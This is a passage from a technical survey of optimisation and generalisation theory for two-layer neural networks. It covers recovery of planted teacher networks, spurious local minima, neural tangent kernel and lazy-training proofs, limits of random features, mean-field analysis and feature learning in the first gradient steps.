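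The matrix of averages may not determine the directions. In a plane, $e_1e_1^\top+e_2e_2^\top$ is the identity matrix, and every other pair of perpendicular unit vectors gives the same sum. A three-dimensional array of averages, called a third-order tensor, does determine the directions. Estimating the full tensor takes about $d^3$ examples, so Zhong and colleagues first project it onto the $k$-dimensional subspace. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. For ReLUs, the third-order average is zero because the expansion has no $h_3$ term, so the method uses a fourth-order average instead.

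This step also finds the sign of each output weight exactly. Rescaling moves the size of each output weight into its hidden vector, so the algorithm can hold the output layer fixed at these signs. Gradient descent then refines the hidden weights, using fresh examples at every step. Near the teacher's weights, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so each step removes a constant fraction of the remaining error.

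The total number of examples is about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times a polynomial in $k$ and in a measure of how close the hidden vectors are to being linearly dependent. This measure can be exponential in $k$. The full guarantee also requires a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU, so it does not cover the plain ReLU.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, changed the loss. For unit hidden vectors $b_i$ in the student and $b_i^*$ in the teacher, with output weights $a_i$ and $a_i^*$, they showed that the average squared error is, up to a constant,

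$$\sum_k c_k^2\,\Big\|\sum_i a_i^*(b_i^*)^{\otimes k}-\sum_i a_i b_i^{\otimes k}\Big\|^2,$$

where $c_k$ is the activation's $k$th Hermite coefficient and $b^{\otimes k}$ is the array of all products of $k$ coordinates of $b$. Minimising the squared error therefore means matching tensors of every order at once. In their experiments, SGD on this loss failed to reach zero error for ReLUs, even with fresh examples at every step.

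Their replacement, $G$, uses only fourth-order information. For orthonormal teacher directions, one term penalises pairs of student vectors that overlap with the same teacher vector, another rewards alignment with a single teacher vector, and a third keeps the lengths close to 1. All local minima of $G$ are global and match the teacher's directions up to order and sign, with slightly different lengths. SGD finds one in polynomial time, and a simple estimate then gives the output weights. Ge and colleagues extend the result to linearly independent directions, but the teacher's output weights must be positive. $G$ doesn't contain the student's predictions, so minimising it is quite different from ordinary training.

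| | Gradient descent trains | Fixed, or found another way | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutzkus and Globerson | One shared filter | Averaging weights fixed at $1/k$ | Patches don't overlap; exact averages |
| Li and Yuan | Deviations from the coordinate axes | Axes fixed; output weights fixed at 1 | Small deviations in both teacher and start |
| Zhong and colleagues | Hidden weights, from a good start | Tensor method finds the start and the output signs | Independent hidden vectors; smooth activation |
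| Ge and colleagues | Hidden weights, on a new loss | Output weights estimated afterwards | Independent hidden vectors; positive output weights |

None of the four theorems covers plain gradient descent on the squared loss, from a random start, for a general ReLU teacher.

### Bad local minima

Such a theorem would be false for a student of the teacher's size. A spurious local minimum is a point where the loss is above its lowest possible value but no small change of the weights reduces it. Safran and Shamir (2017) proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that these points exist for teachers with 6 to 20 orthonormal hidden vectors and all output weights equal to 1.

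They had no formula for the minima, so they ran gradient descent until it stalled at a positive loss and then certified the stopping point by computer. Suppose the gradient there has length at most $\epsilon$, the smallest curvature is $\lambda>0$, and $B$ bounds the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction changes the loss by at least

$$-\epsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3.$$

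If $\epsilon$ is tiny, this is positive for some small $t$. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius $t$ than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside. Safran and Shamir checked these bounds with arithmetic that rules out rounding errors. For six units, the minimum lies within about $10^{-7}$ of the stopping point and has a loss of 0.025, so it can't be a global minimum.

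At this minimum, five student units nearly match five of the teacher's units. The sixth points partly away from the remaining teacher unit, with a component of $-0.60$ along it. The other five compensate with a component of $0.31$ each along that teacher unit.

Random starts often lead to such points. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes, and the table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

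| Teacher units | Student of equal size | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

Extra student units help a great deal, but they don't remove every bad minimum. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the minima into families by the number of student units that point away from teacher units. Adding student units destabilises the families with few such units, but families with more can remain stable. In their simulations with 17 teacher units, two extra student units brought the final loss close to zero in most runs.

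Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three ReLUs in two dimensions for which every student with three or more units has a spurious minimum. Widening the student therefore doesn't eliminate spurious minima in this case. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training ends at one, so wide students may still usually succeed.

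Adding a trainable linear function of the input to both networks removes this minimum. Since $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$, a ReLU network is a sum of absolute values plus a linear function. The added function can fit the linear part, so the hidden directions only have to fit the absolute values. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, with this addition, there are no spurious minima with non-negative student output weights, provided that the teacher's directions lie in a plane, its output weights are positive and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

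The problem is easier with two units. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied two teacher vectors of length 1 at an angle of up to 90°, with all output weights fixed at 1. They proved that every stationary point where both student vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle. This settled a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian for these angles. With exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, gradient descent converges to the teacher's weights from almost every starting point.

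When the student's initial weights are small, both of its vectors first turn towards the line halfway between the teacher's vectors, and only later separate. For perpendicular teacher vectors, the loss is about 0.66 for a student with zero weights and 0.09 at the saddle where the two student vectors coincide. So most of the improvement comes before either student unit matches its own teacher unit. For suitable small initial weights, the time the vectors take to separate grows like $\log d$.

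### From planted networks to natural data

These theorems show that a non-convex loss doesn't by itself prevent gradient descent from finding useful directions. But their assumptions are far from the conditions of learning on natural data. The labels of a photo collection almost certainly don't come from a small ReLU network, so there may be no true weights to recover. A learner also wouldn't know how many hidden units to use. And good prediction doesn't require recovering the teacher's weights, since a wide student can compute the same function with many different sets of weights.

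The Gaussian assumption is probably the harder one to drop. The formula for $K$ relies on the distribution being the same in every direction, and the tensor method requires knowing the distribution's moments. Rescaling real data can give it the right covariance but doesn't make it Gaussian.

Brutzkus and Globerson tested how much the inputs matter by labelling two sets of 800 examples with the same filter. On Gaussian inputs, AdaGrad, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, recovered the filter. On inputs built from a hard combinatorial puzzle, it stalled at a loss of 0.06, when a filter of all zeros already gives a loss of around 0.1. Neither set resembles natural data, so the experiment doesn't show whether photographs are closer to the Gaussian inputs or the puzzle inputs.

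Spurious minima are more informative about practice. Gradient descent usually gets stuck in one once the teacher has a dozen or more orthonormal units, even with Gaussian inputs, exact labels and a student with as many units as the teacher. Extra width is therefore plausibly part of why ordinary training works.

Recovering a planted network gives no direct evidence about hierarchical learning. Each of the teacher's features is a ReLU of one projection of the raw input, so the student never has to build one feature out of another.

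## What do the proofs for very wide networks show?

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, one or two extra hidden units were often enough to avoid bad local minima. From 2018, theorists studied networks with far more hidden units than training examples. They proved, without assuming a teacher network or Gaussian inputs, that gradient descent fits the training data perfectly. The proofs work because each hidden weight vector barely moves during training, which makes the network easy to analyse but also means that the hidden layer learns almost nothing.

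### Learning with fixed features

A kernel method fixes a list of features $\phi(x)$ before it sees any labels, and then fits a linear function $c\cdot\phi(x)$ to the data. The squared loss is convex in $c$, so there are no bad local minima. Each gradient step adds multiples of $\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)$ to $c$. If $c$ starts at zero, the learned function therefore always has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i K(x_i,x),\qquad K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

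The function $K$, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The method needs no other information about the features, so the list $\phi$ can be infinitely long.

A two-layer network becomes a kernel method if its hidden weights stay at their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. Theorists then call the hidden units' outputs random features. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht developed this technique in the 2000s to approximate kernels with infinitely many features using less computation.

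### The neural tangent kernel

Ordinary training changes the hidden weights too. But if they change only slightly, a first-order expansion describes the network well. Write the network as

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x),$$

where each $a_r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$ and stays fixed, and each $w_r$ starts at a standard Gaussian vector $w_r(0)$. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ keeps the initial output about the same size at any width. To first order,

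$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma'(w_r(0)\cdot x)\;x\cdot\big(w_r-w_r(0)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the network at the start. The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes, so training the hidden weights is also approximately a kernel method. Its $md$ features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden weights.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the corresponding kernel. Since $\sigma'$ is either 1 or 0 for a ReLU, $K(x,x')$ is $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of hidden units that are active on both inputs at the start. If the inputs have length 1 and lie at an angle $\theta$, a random unit is active on both with probability $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. In a very wide network the kernel is therefore close to

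$$K(x,x')=\frac{(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

For two inputs 60° apart this gives $1/6$, and for an input paired with itself it gives $1/2$. If training also changes the output weights, the kernel gains a second term, which is the random-features kernel.

### Why the training error reaches zero

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's result concerned infinitely wide layers, smooth activations and a finite training time. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved a version for two-layer ReLU networks of finite width that holds for the whole of training. They assume $n$ training inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, and bounded labels. Let $u(t)$ be the list of the network's predictions on these inputs and $y$ the list of labels. With infinitesimally small steps on half the summed squared error, the chain rule gives

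$$\frac{du}{dt}=H(t)\,\big(y-u(t)\big),$$

where the matrix entry $H_{ij}(t)$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$ times the fraction of units active on both $x_i$ and $x_j$ at time $t$.

If $H$ never changed, the error would split into components along the eigenvectors of $H$, each shrinking exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For two training inputs 60° apart, $H$ has eigenvalue $2/3$ in the direction $(1,1)$ and $1/3$ in the direction $(1,-1)$, so training would fit two equal labels twice as fast as two opposite ones. Every component would shrink to zero as long as all the eigenvalues were positive.

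The first step of the proof is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $H(0)$, the matrix at the random start. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width matrix $H^\infty$; $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. At a width of order $n^2/\lambda_0^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, $H(0)$ is close enough to $H^\infty$ that the smallest eigenvalue of $H(0)$ is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$.

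Next, Du and colleagues show that small weight changes hardly affect $H$, which depends on the weights only through which units are active on which inputs. If $w_r$ moves by less than $R$, unit $r$ can switch on or off for input $x_i$ only if $|w_r(0)\cdot x_i|<R$, which has probability at most $0.8R$. For $R$ of order $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, where $\delta$ is the theorem's allowed failure probability, so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above $\tfrac12\lambda_0$.

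While it does, the squared error $|y-u|^2$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$. The gradient for each hidden vector has length at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,|y-u|$. Adding this up over all time shows that no hidden vector ever moves further than

$$\frac{2\sqrt n\,|y-u(0)|}{\lambda_0\sqrt m}.$$

So the eigenvalues stay large if the weights move less than $R$, and the weights move only this far if the eigenvalues stay large. Once $m$ is big enough to make this distance smaller than $R$, neither condition can be the first to fail. Since $|y-u(0)|^2$ is of order $n/\delta$ at most, a width of order

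$$m=\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

is enough. Ordinary gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda_0/n^2$ also converges, and each step multiplies the squared error by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$.

For a thousand examples, $n^6$ alone is $10^{18}$ hidden units, so the theorem doesn't cover any network that people train. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce the required width. In their experiments with 1,000 random inputs and random labels, wider networks did train faster, and they had fewer units switch on or off and stayed closer to their starting weights.

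### Lazy training

The output can change enough to fit every label even though the weights hardly move, because many small changes add up. Each of the $m$ units moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ and affects the output with a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so it changes the output by about $1/m$. If these changes all push the output the same way, their sum has constant size.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this behaviour lazy training and show that it also occurs in models other than wide networks. Multiplying the output by a large enough factor makes almost any model lazy if its output starts near zero. The weights then need to move only a little to change the output by a given amount, and over such a short distance the model is nearly linear in them. A two-layer ReLU network also becomes lazy if its random initial weights are large.

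A lazy network fits its labels with features it had before training. It isn't an example of hierarchical learning, because no layer learns features that another layer could build on.

### Which targets a lazy network learns

Du and colleagues' theorem holds for any bounded labels, including coin flips, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions on new data. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, supplied one. They showed that the hidden weights, taken together as one long vector, move a distance of about $\sqrt{y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y}$. Networks within a short distance of the start form a small class with little capacity to fit noise. So for a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the average loss on new data is at most about

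$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y}{n}}.$$

The width doesn't appear in this bound, although the proof still requires it to be a large polynomial in $n$.

Gradient descent fits labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues faster and needs fewer examples to learn them. For the two inputs 60° apart, $y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y$ is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite ones. For $n$ random labels of $\pm1$, its average is at least $2n$, which makes the bound useless. This is correct, because random labels can't be predicted on new inputs. Arora and colleagues computed these quantities for two classes of images from the datasets MNIST and CIFAR. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors. As they replaced more of the true labels with random ones, the bound and the test error rose together.

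A target is learnable in this way if $y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y$ stays bounded as the number of examples grows. For $y=\alpha(\beta\cdot x)^p$, where $p$ is 1 or any even number, Arora and colleagues proved that

$$\sqrt{y^\top (H^\infty)^{-1}y}\le 3p\,|\alpha|\,|\beta|^p.$$

For a sum of such terms, the bounds add. This covers linear and quadratic functions, cosines, and two-layer teachers whose activation is an even power. Odd powers above 1 are missing because, with $t=x\cdot x'$, the kernel expands as

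$$\frac{t}{4}+\frac{t^2}{2\pi}+\frac{t^4}{12\pi}+\cdots.$$

Every two-layer ReLU network without biases has the same limitation, since it is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values, which are even functions.

In high dimension, the number of examples in the bound grows quickly with the degree $p$. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere, $\beta\cdot x$ is typically about $|\beta|/\sqrt d$. For the labels to have a typical size of 1, $|\alpha||\beta|^p$ must then be about $d^{p/2}$, which makes the number of examples in the bound proportional to $d^p$.

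### The price of fixed features

This limitation comes from the fixed features, so a better proof could not remove it. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) illustrates this with a linear target $w^*\cdot x$ and features $w_r\cdot x$ in random directions. Combining $m$ such features can produce only functions $v\cdot x$ with $v$ in the $m$-dimensional subspace that the $w_r$ span. On average, this subspace captures a fraction $m/d$ of the squared length of $w^*$. If $m\le d/2$ and $w^*$ has length 1, the squared error is almost certainly at least $1/4$, whatever the output weights. A single unit can avoid this error if training can turn its weights towards $w^*$.

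Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out how many random features are needed to fit polynomials of each degree when the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. On this sphere, the polynomials of degree $\ell$ that are orthogonal to all lower degrees form a space of about $d^\ell/\ell!$ dimensions. Because the random hidden vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, the features have to cover this whole space to be sure of capturing one particular target in it.

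Ghorbani and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large $d$, the fit improves in sharp steps. The results below apply when the limiting number lies between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, with a small margin at each end.

| Learner | Limiting number | Part of the target it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, unlimited examples | $m$ hidden units | Degree $\ell$ and below |
| Linearised hidden layer, unlimited examples | $m$ hidden units | Degree $\ell+1$ and below |
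| Any rotation-invariant kernel method, unlimited width | $n$ examples | At most degree $\ell$ |

The linearised hidden layer gains one degree because each unit provides $d$ features instead of one. The limit on examples follows from the limit on random features, because a kernel method's predictor is a combination of the $n$ functions $K(x_i,\cdot)$, each in effect a random feature whose hidden vector is a training input. Kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, reaches the limit for suitable kernels, even when the penalty is so small that the predictor fits the training labels almost exactly.

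The target $x_1^3-3x_1$ depends on only one coordinate, but a rotation-invariant kernel can't exploit this. It does no better than always predicting zero until it has nearly $d^3$ examples. Adding layers doesn't help a lazy network here, because the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with standard Gaussian initial weights is rotation-invariant at any depth.

The limits showed up in simulations with 30 to 50 input dimensions, where random features did no better than the trivial predictor on a quadratic target. The linearised hidden layer learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that two-layer networks with a number of units proportional to $d$ can approximate both targets, but they chose the hidden weights using knowledge of the target.

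How much this matters depends on the target. A single ReLU without a bias is close to a quadratic polynomial. In its Hermite expansion, the terms above degree 1 contribute only 0.09 to its average squared output of 0.5, and those above degree 2 only 0.011. So a kernel method with somewhat more than $d^2$ examples can predict such a unit quite well, but it needs far more to remove the remaining error. By contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that, under some conditions on the activation, gradient descent on a single unit needs only about $d\log d$ examples and that its error keeps falling with more examples.

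### A single ReLU that random features can't fit

Yehudai and Shamir proved an exponential lower bound for ReLUs with biases. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, and draw $m$ features from any distribution chosen without knowledge of the target. The features may be deep networks or kernel functions, as long as their size is not too exponential in $d$. Then there is a target $\sigma(w^*\cdot x+b^*)$, with $|w^*|=d^3$ and $|b^*|\le 6d^4+1$, such that with high probability a squared error of at most $1/50$ requires

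$$m\cdot\max_r|u_r|\ \ge\ \frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4},$$

where the $u_r$ are the output weights and $c$ is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of their weights must be exponential. If the features begin with a random linear map of the input, as in an ordinary network at the start of training, the bound holds for every direction of $w^*$.

The proof combines about $6d^2$ ReLUs in the same direction, with evenly spaced biases and alternating signs, into a zigzag wave. Waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated. As with parities, any fixed function therefore has only an exponentially small correlation with a typical wave, and a moderate combination of such functions can't approximate it. If the features could fit every ReLU in the wave, adding those fits together would fit the wave too, so there must be at least one ReLU that the features can't fit.

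The theorem is weaker than it first appears because the weights in it are large. If we divide everything by $d^3$, the target becomes a ReLU with a weight vector of length 1, and the permitted squared error becomes $1/(50d^6)$. The theorem therefore rules out very accurate approximation, but a low-degree polynomial could still give a rough one. Even so, it shows that fixed features can't fully explain why gradient descent learns a single neuron.

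### Recent guarantees in the lazy regime

Newer theorems have reduced the required width and given better rates for generalisation, but many still work by keeping the network close to a kernel method. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks with any number of layers $L$ and a smooth activation. After $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$, they bound the average squared difference between the network and kernel gradient descent by a constant times

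$$\frac{C^L d\,(\eta T)^4}{m}.$$

With SGD, the exponent of $\eta T$ rises to 5, and choosing examples at random adds an error of order $\eta$. Any guarantee for the kernel method therefore transfers to a wide enough network. The excess risk falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel and $\gamma$ measures the kernel's capacity. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all targets that meet these conditions.

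For $\beta=1/2$ and $\gamma=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ and gradient descent requires a width that grows like $d\,n^{5/2}$. This is far less than $n^6$, though the two theorems have different assumptions and goals. Zhou and colleagues list earlier results with the same rate for shallow networks with smooth activations. A result for one-pass SGD requires width exponential in $n$, while a later result for full gradient descent requires only polynomial width.

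All these results are optimal only relative to a smoothness condition that the kernel defines. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated that on a high-dimensional sphere, the kernel's eigenvalues for degree-$p$ polynomials shrink like $d^{-p}$. A target such as $x_1^3-3x_1$ therefore meets the condition only with a constant that grows as a power of $d$. Even at the optimal rate in $n$, learning this target still takes about $d^3$ examples.

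### The mean-field limit

A different scaling lets the hidden weights move however wide the network is. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, divide the sum by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

Each unit now contributes only $1/m$ of the output. If every unit moved by $1/\sqrt m$, the output would hardly change. To fit the labels, the units must therefore move by an amount that doesn't shrink with the width, and the step size per unit is large enough to allow this.

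Write $\theta_i$ for all the weights of unit $i$. The order of the units doesn't matter, so the network is an average over a cloud of points $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$. In the limit of infinite width the cloud becomes a probability distribution $\rho$, and the average squared error is

$$R(\rho)=\mathbb{E}[y^2]+2\int V(\theta)\,d\rho(\theta)+\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,d\rho(\theta)\,d\rho(\theta').$$

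Here $V(\theta)$ is minus the average product of the label and the unit's output, and $U(\theta,\theta')$ is the average product of two units' outputs. During training, up to a rescaling of time, the distribution follows the equation

$$\partial_t\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla\Psi),\qquad \Psi(\theta)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,d\rho(\theta').$$

Each unit moves downhill on $\Psi$, whose shape depends on the positions of all the other units. Mei and colleagues proved that one-pass SGD stays close to the solution of this equation when the width is much larger than the number of weights per unit and the steps are small.

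$R$ is a convex function of $\rho$, but convexity alone does not guarantee that training finds the minimum. Gradient descent can move units from one region to another only through the points in between, so it may get stuck even though some other distribution would have a lower loss.

Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if training an infinitely wide network with infinitesimally small steps converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem requires a suitably spread-out starting distribution and a form of homogeneity, such as that of a ReLU unit without a bias, whose contribution quadruples when all its weights double.

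Suppose training approaches a point that isn't a global minimum. The loss is convex in $\rho$, so adding a small number of units in some direction would reduce it. The initial distribution has units in every direction, and training preserves enough of this coverage for some units to lie in that direction. By homogeneity, gradient descent makes those units grow, which moves the network away from that point.

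| | Kernel scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Movement of each hidden vector | About $1/\sqrt m$ | Does not shrink with $m$ |
| Features in the infinite-width limit | Fixed at the random start | Change during training |
| Typical guarantee | Zero training error at polynomial width, at a geometric rate | Global minimum in the limit, with no rate |

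Chizat and Bach describe their result as "nonquantitative". Their proof requires some units in the useful direction, but a random start may put hardly any there in high dimension. For $d=100$, fewer than one random direction in ten million has an overlap of at least 0.5 with a given direction, and the fraction shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. A network may therefore need exponentially many units to behave like the infinitely wide one, or a very long time for the few useful units to grow. In their experiments, however, moderately sized networks reached the global minimum and did far better than networks with a very large set of fixed units and only the output weights trained.

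Mei and colleagues prove a more quantitative result for SGD with added noise and a penalty on large weights. They show that this version of SGD comes close to the global minimum in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the width. But the number of steps can depend on the dimension, and the general theorem doesn't show that this dependence is polynomial.

Proofs of polynomial bounds usually use the structure of a particular target. *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (2024) cites one such proof, *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023), a mean-field analysis with polynomial width, samples and time. Other proofs avoid the infinite-width limit and follow the hidden weights directly through their first few gradient steps.

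## What does the hidden layer learn in its first gradient steps?

At the start of training, the hidden weights are random and independent of the data, so the first gradient is simple enough to calculate. Many proofs use this fact to analyze a two-stage procedure. The first stage takes one or a few large gradient steps on the hidden weights while holding the output weights fixed. The second stage freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights. Zhang and colleagues take many steps in the first stage, while *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) uses one.

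The second stage is a convex problem, as with random features. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) gives a simple version of the resulting guarantee. With high probability, the loss on new data is at most the lowest loss that any output weights of bounded length could reach with the frozen features, plus two error terms, one that shrinks like $1/T$ over $T$ training steps and one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ examples. The hard part of the proof is therefore to show that the first stage produces features that some output weights can combine into a good predictor.

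### Where the first gradient points

Take a ReLU network with zero biases, hidden vectors of length 1 and output weights of $\pm1$. Theorists usually start the units in cancelling pairs, with the same hidden vector and opposite output weights, so the error $f(x)-y$ is just $-y$. With half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient for $w_i$ is then $-a_i\,g(w_i)$, where

$$g(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}\big].$$

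No other unit appears in this formula, so a proof can treat each one separately.

For Gaussian inputs, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, expand $g$ using the Hermite coefficients of the ReLU:

$$g(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f^*]+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\big(\mathbb{E}[f^*]\,w+Hw\big)+\cdots,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 f^*].$$

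The matrix $H$ is the average of the target's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. If the target depends on only $r$ directions, it doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to all of them. Its gradient therefore lies in the $r$-dimensional subspace these directions span, and so does $Hw$ for any random vector $w$.

But $Hw$ has length only about $1/\sqrt d$, the typical overlap between $w$ and a fixed direction, while the terms from the target's mean and linear part have constant size. The mean pushes each unit along its own random starting vector, and the linear part pushes all units along the same line. Damian and colleagues therefore estimate the mean and linear part from the data, subtract them from the labels before training, and add them back to the final prediction.

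### A quadratic target by hand

Let $f^*(x)=x_1x_2$, which has no mean or linear part. For Gaussian inputs, Stein's lemma states that $\mathbb{E}[x\,F(x)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(x)]$. Apply it to $F(x)=x_1x_2\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}$. Differentiating $x_1x_2$ gives $(x_2,x_1,0,\dots,0)$ wherever the unit is active, and the average of this is $(w_2,w_1,0,\dots,0)/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The jump at $w\cdot x=0$ contributes $w/\sqrt{2\pi}$ times the average of $x_1x_2$ on that plane, which is $-w_1w_2$. So

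$$g(w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Big((w_2,w_1,0,\dots,0)-w_1w_2\,w\Big).$$

Here are two starting vectors in four dimensions.

| Start $w$ | $Hw$ | $\sqrt{2\pi}\,g(w)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\;0.5,\;0.5,\;0.5)$ | $(0.5,\;0.5,\;0,\;0)$ | $(0.375,\;0.375,\;-0.125,\;-0.125)$ |
| $(0.5,\;-0.5,\;0.5,\;0.5)$ | $(-0.5,\;0.5,\;0,\;0)$ | $(-0.375,\;0.375,\;0.125,\;0.125)$ |

The gradient is already concentrated on the two relevant coordinates, and more so in higher dimensions. With $d=100$ and every coordinate of $w$ equal to 0.1, $\sqrt{2\pi}\,g(w)$ is 0.099 in each relevant coordinate and $-0.001$ in each of the others. The relevant part has length 0.14, and the part in the other 98 coordinates has length 0.01.

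Damian and colleagues add weight decay to the first step, with a strength that exactly cancels the old weights. The new hidden vector is then a multiple of $g(w)$, and a step size of order $\sqrt d$ brings its length back to about 1. In the example, the two units now point roughly along $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$, or in the opposite directions if their output weights are negative. These directions are useful because

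$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

The output layer now has to build squares out of ReLUs. It can't do this while the biases are zero, because doubling the input would double the network's output, whereas $x_1x_2$ would quadruple. The proof therefore redraws the biases at random after the first step. ReLUs with many different biases can approximate a square, since

$$z^2=2\int_0^\infty\big(\sigma(z-b)+\sigma(-z-b)\big)\,db.$$

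With a finite number $n$ of examples, the measured gradient also contains noise. Wu's *Feature learning in two-layer neural networks under structured data* compares this noise, which has a length of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, with a signal of size $1/\sqrt d$, which stands out only when $n$ is of order $d^2$. If the target depends on one direction and its Hermite expansion starts at degree $k$ (its information exponent), the signal has size $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, and a single step needs about $d^k$ examples.

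### Polynomials that depend on a few directions

Damian and colleagues' main theorem covers polynomials of degree $p$ that depend on $r$ directions. After the first step, the hidden vectors lie close to the $r$-dimensional relevant subspace and spread out within it. The second stage is then a random-features problem in $r$ dimensions instead of $d$. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and the conditioning of $H$, the procedure needs

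$$n\approx d^2r+d\,r^p$$

examples and about $r^p$ hidden units, whereas a kernel method needs about $d^p$ examples. For $d=1{,}000$, $r=2$ and $p=4$, that is about two million examples instead of a trillion. Using new examples for the second stage reduces $d\,r^p$ to $r^p$, because the frozen features are then independent of the data that the output layer fits. For quadratic targets such as $x_1x_2$, the $d^2r$ term means that the theorem shows no advantage over kernels.

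The theorem requires $H$ to have rank $r$, so that every relevant direction affects the target's average second derivatives. The target $x_1^2+x_2^3$ fails this condition, because $H$ has a nonzero entry only for $x_1$. After the procedure removes the linear part, $Hw$ therefore has no $x_2$ component. If $H$ has rank $r$ but one of its nonzero eigenvalues is close to zero, the required number of examples grows by a factor that can be exponential in $p$.

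Learners restricted to correlational queries need some condition of this kind. Damian and colleagues show that learning degree-$p$ Hermite polynomials of a single unknown direction requires a tolerance of about $d^{-p/4}$. This suggests that gradient descent needs at least $d^{p/2}$ examples, although they call this step heuristic because sampling noise is random, while the query model allows worst-case errors.

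Their experiment shows how a low-degree part of the target can help a network learn a high-degree part. The target was $(h_2(x_1)+h_4(x_1))/\sqrt2$ in ten dimensions, with noisy labels. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic half, which left a squared error of 0.5. As the number of examples grew, the two-stage method's excess error fell suddenly to almost zero without first leveling off at 0.5, even with 100 hidden units. The quadratic part reveals the direction, and once the hidden units point along it, the output layer can fit both parts at once.

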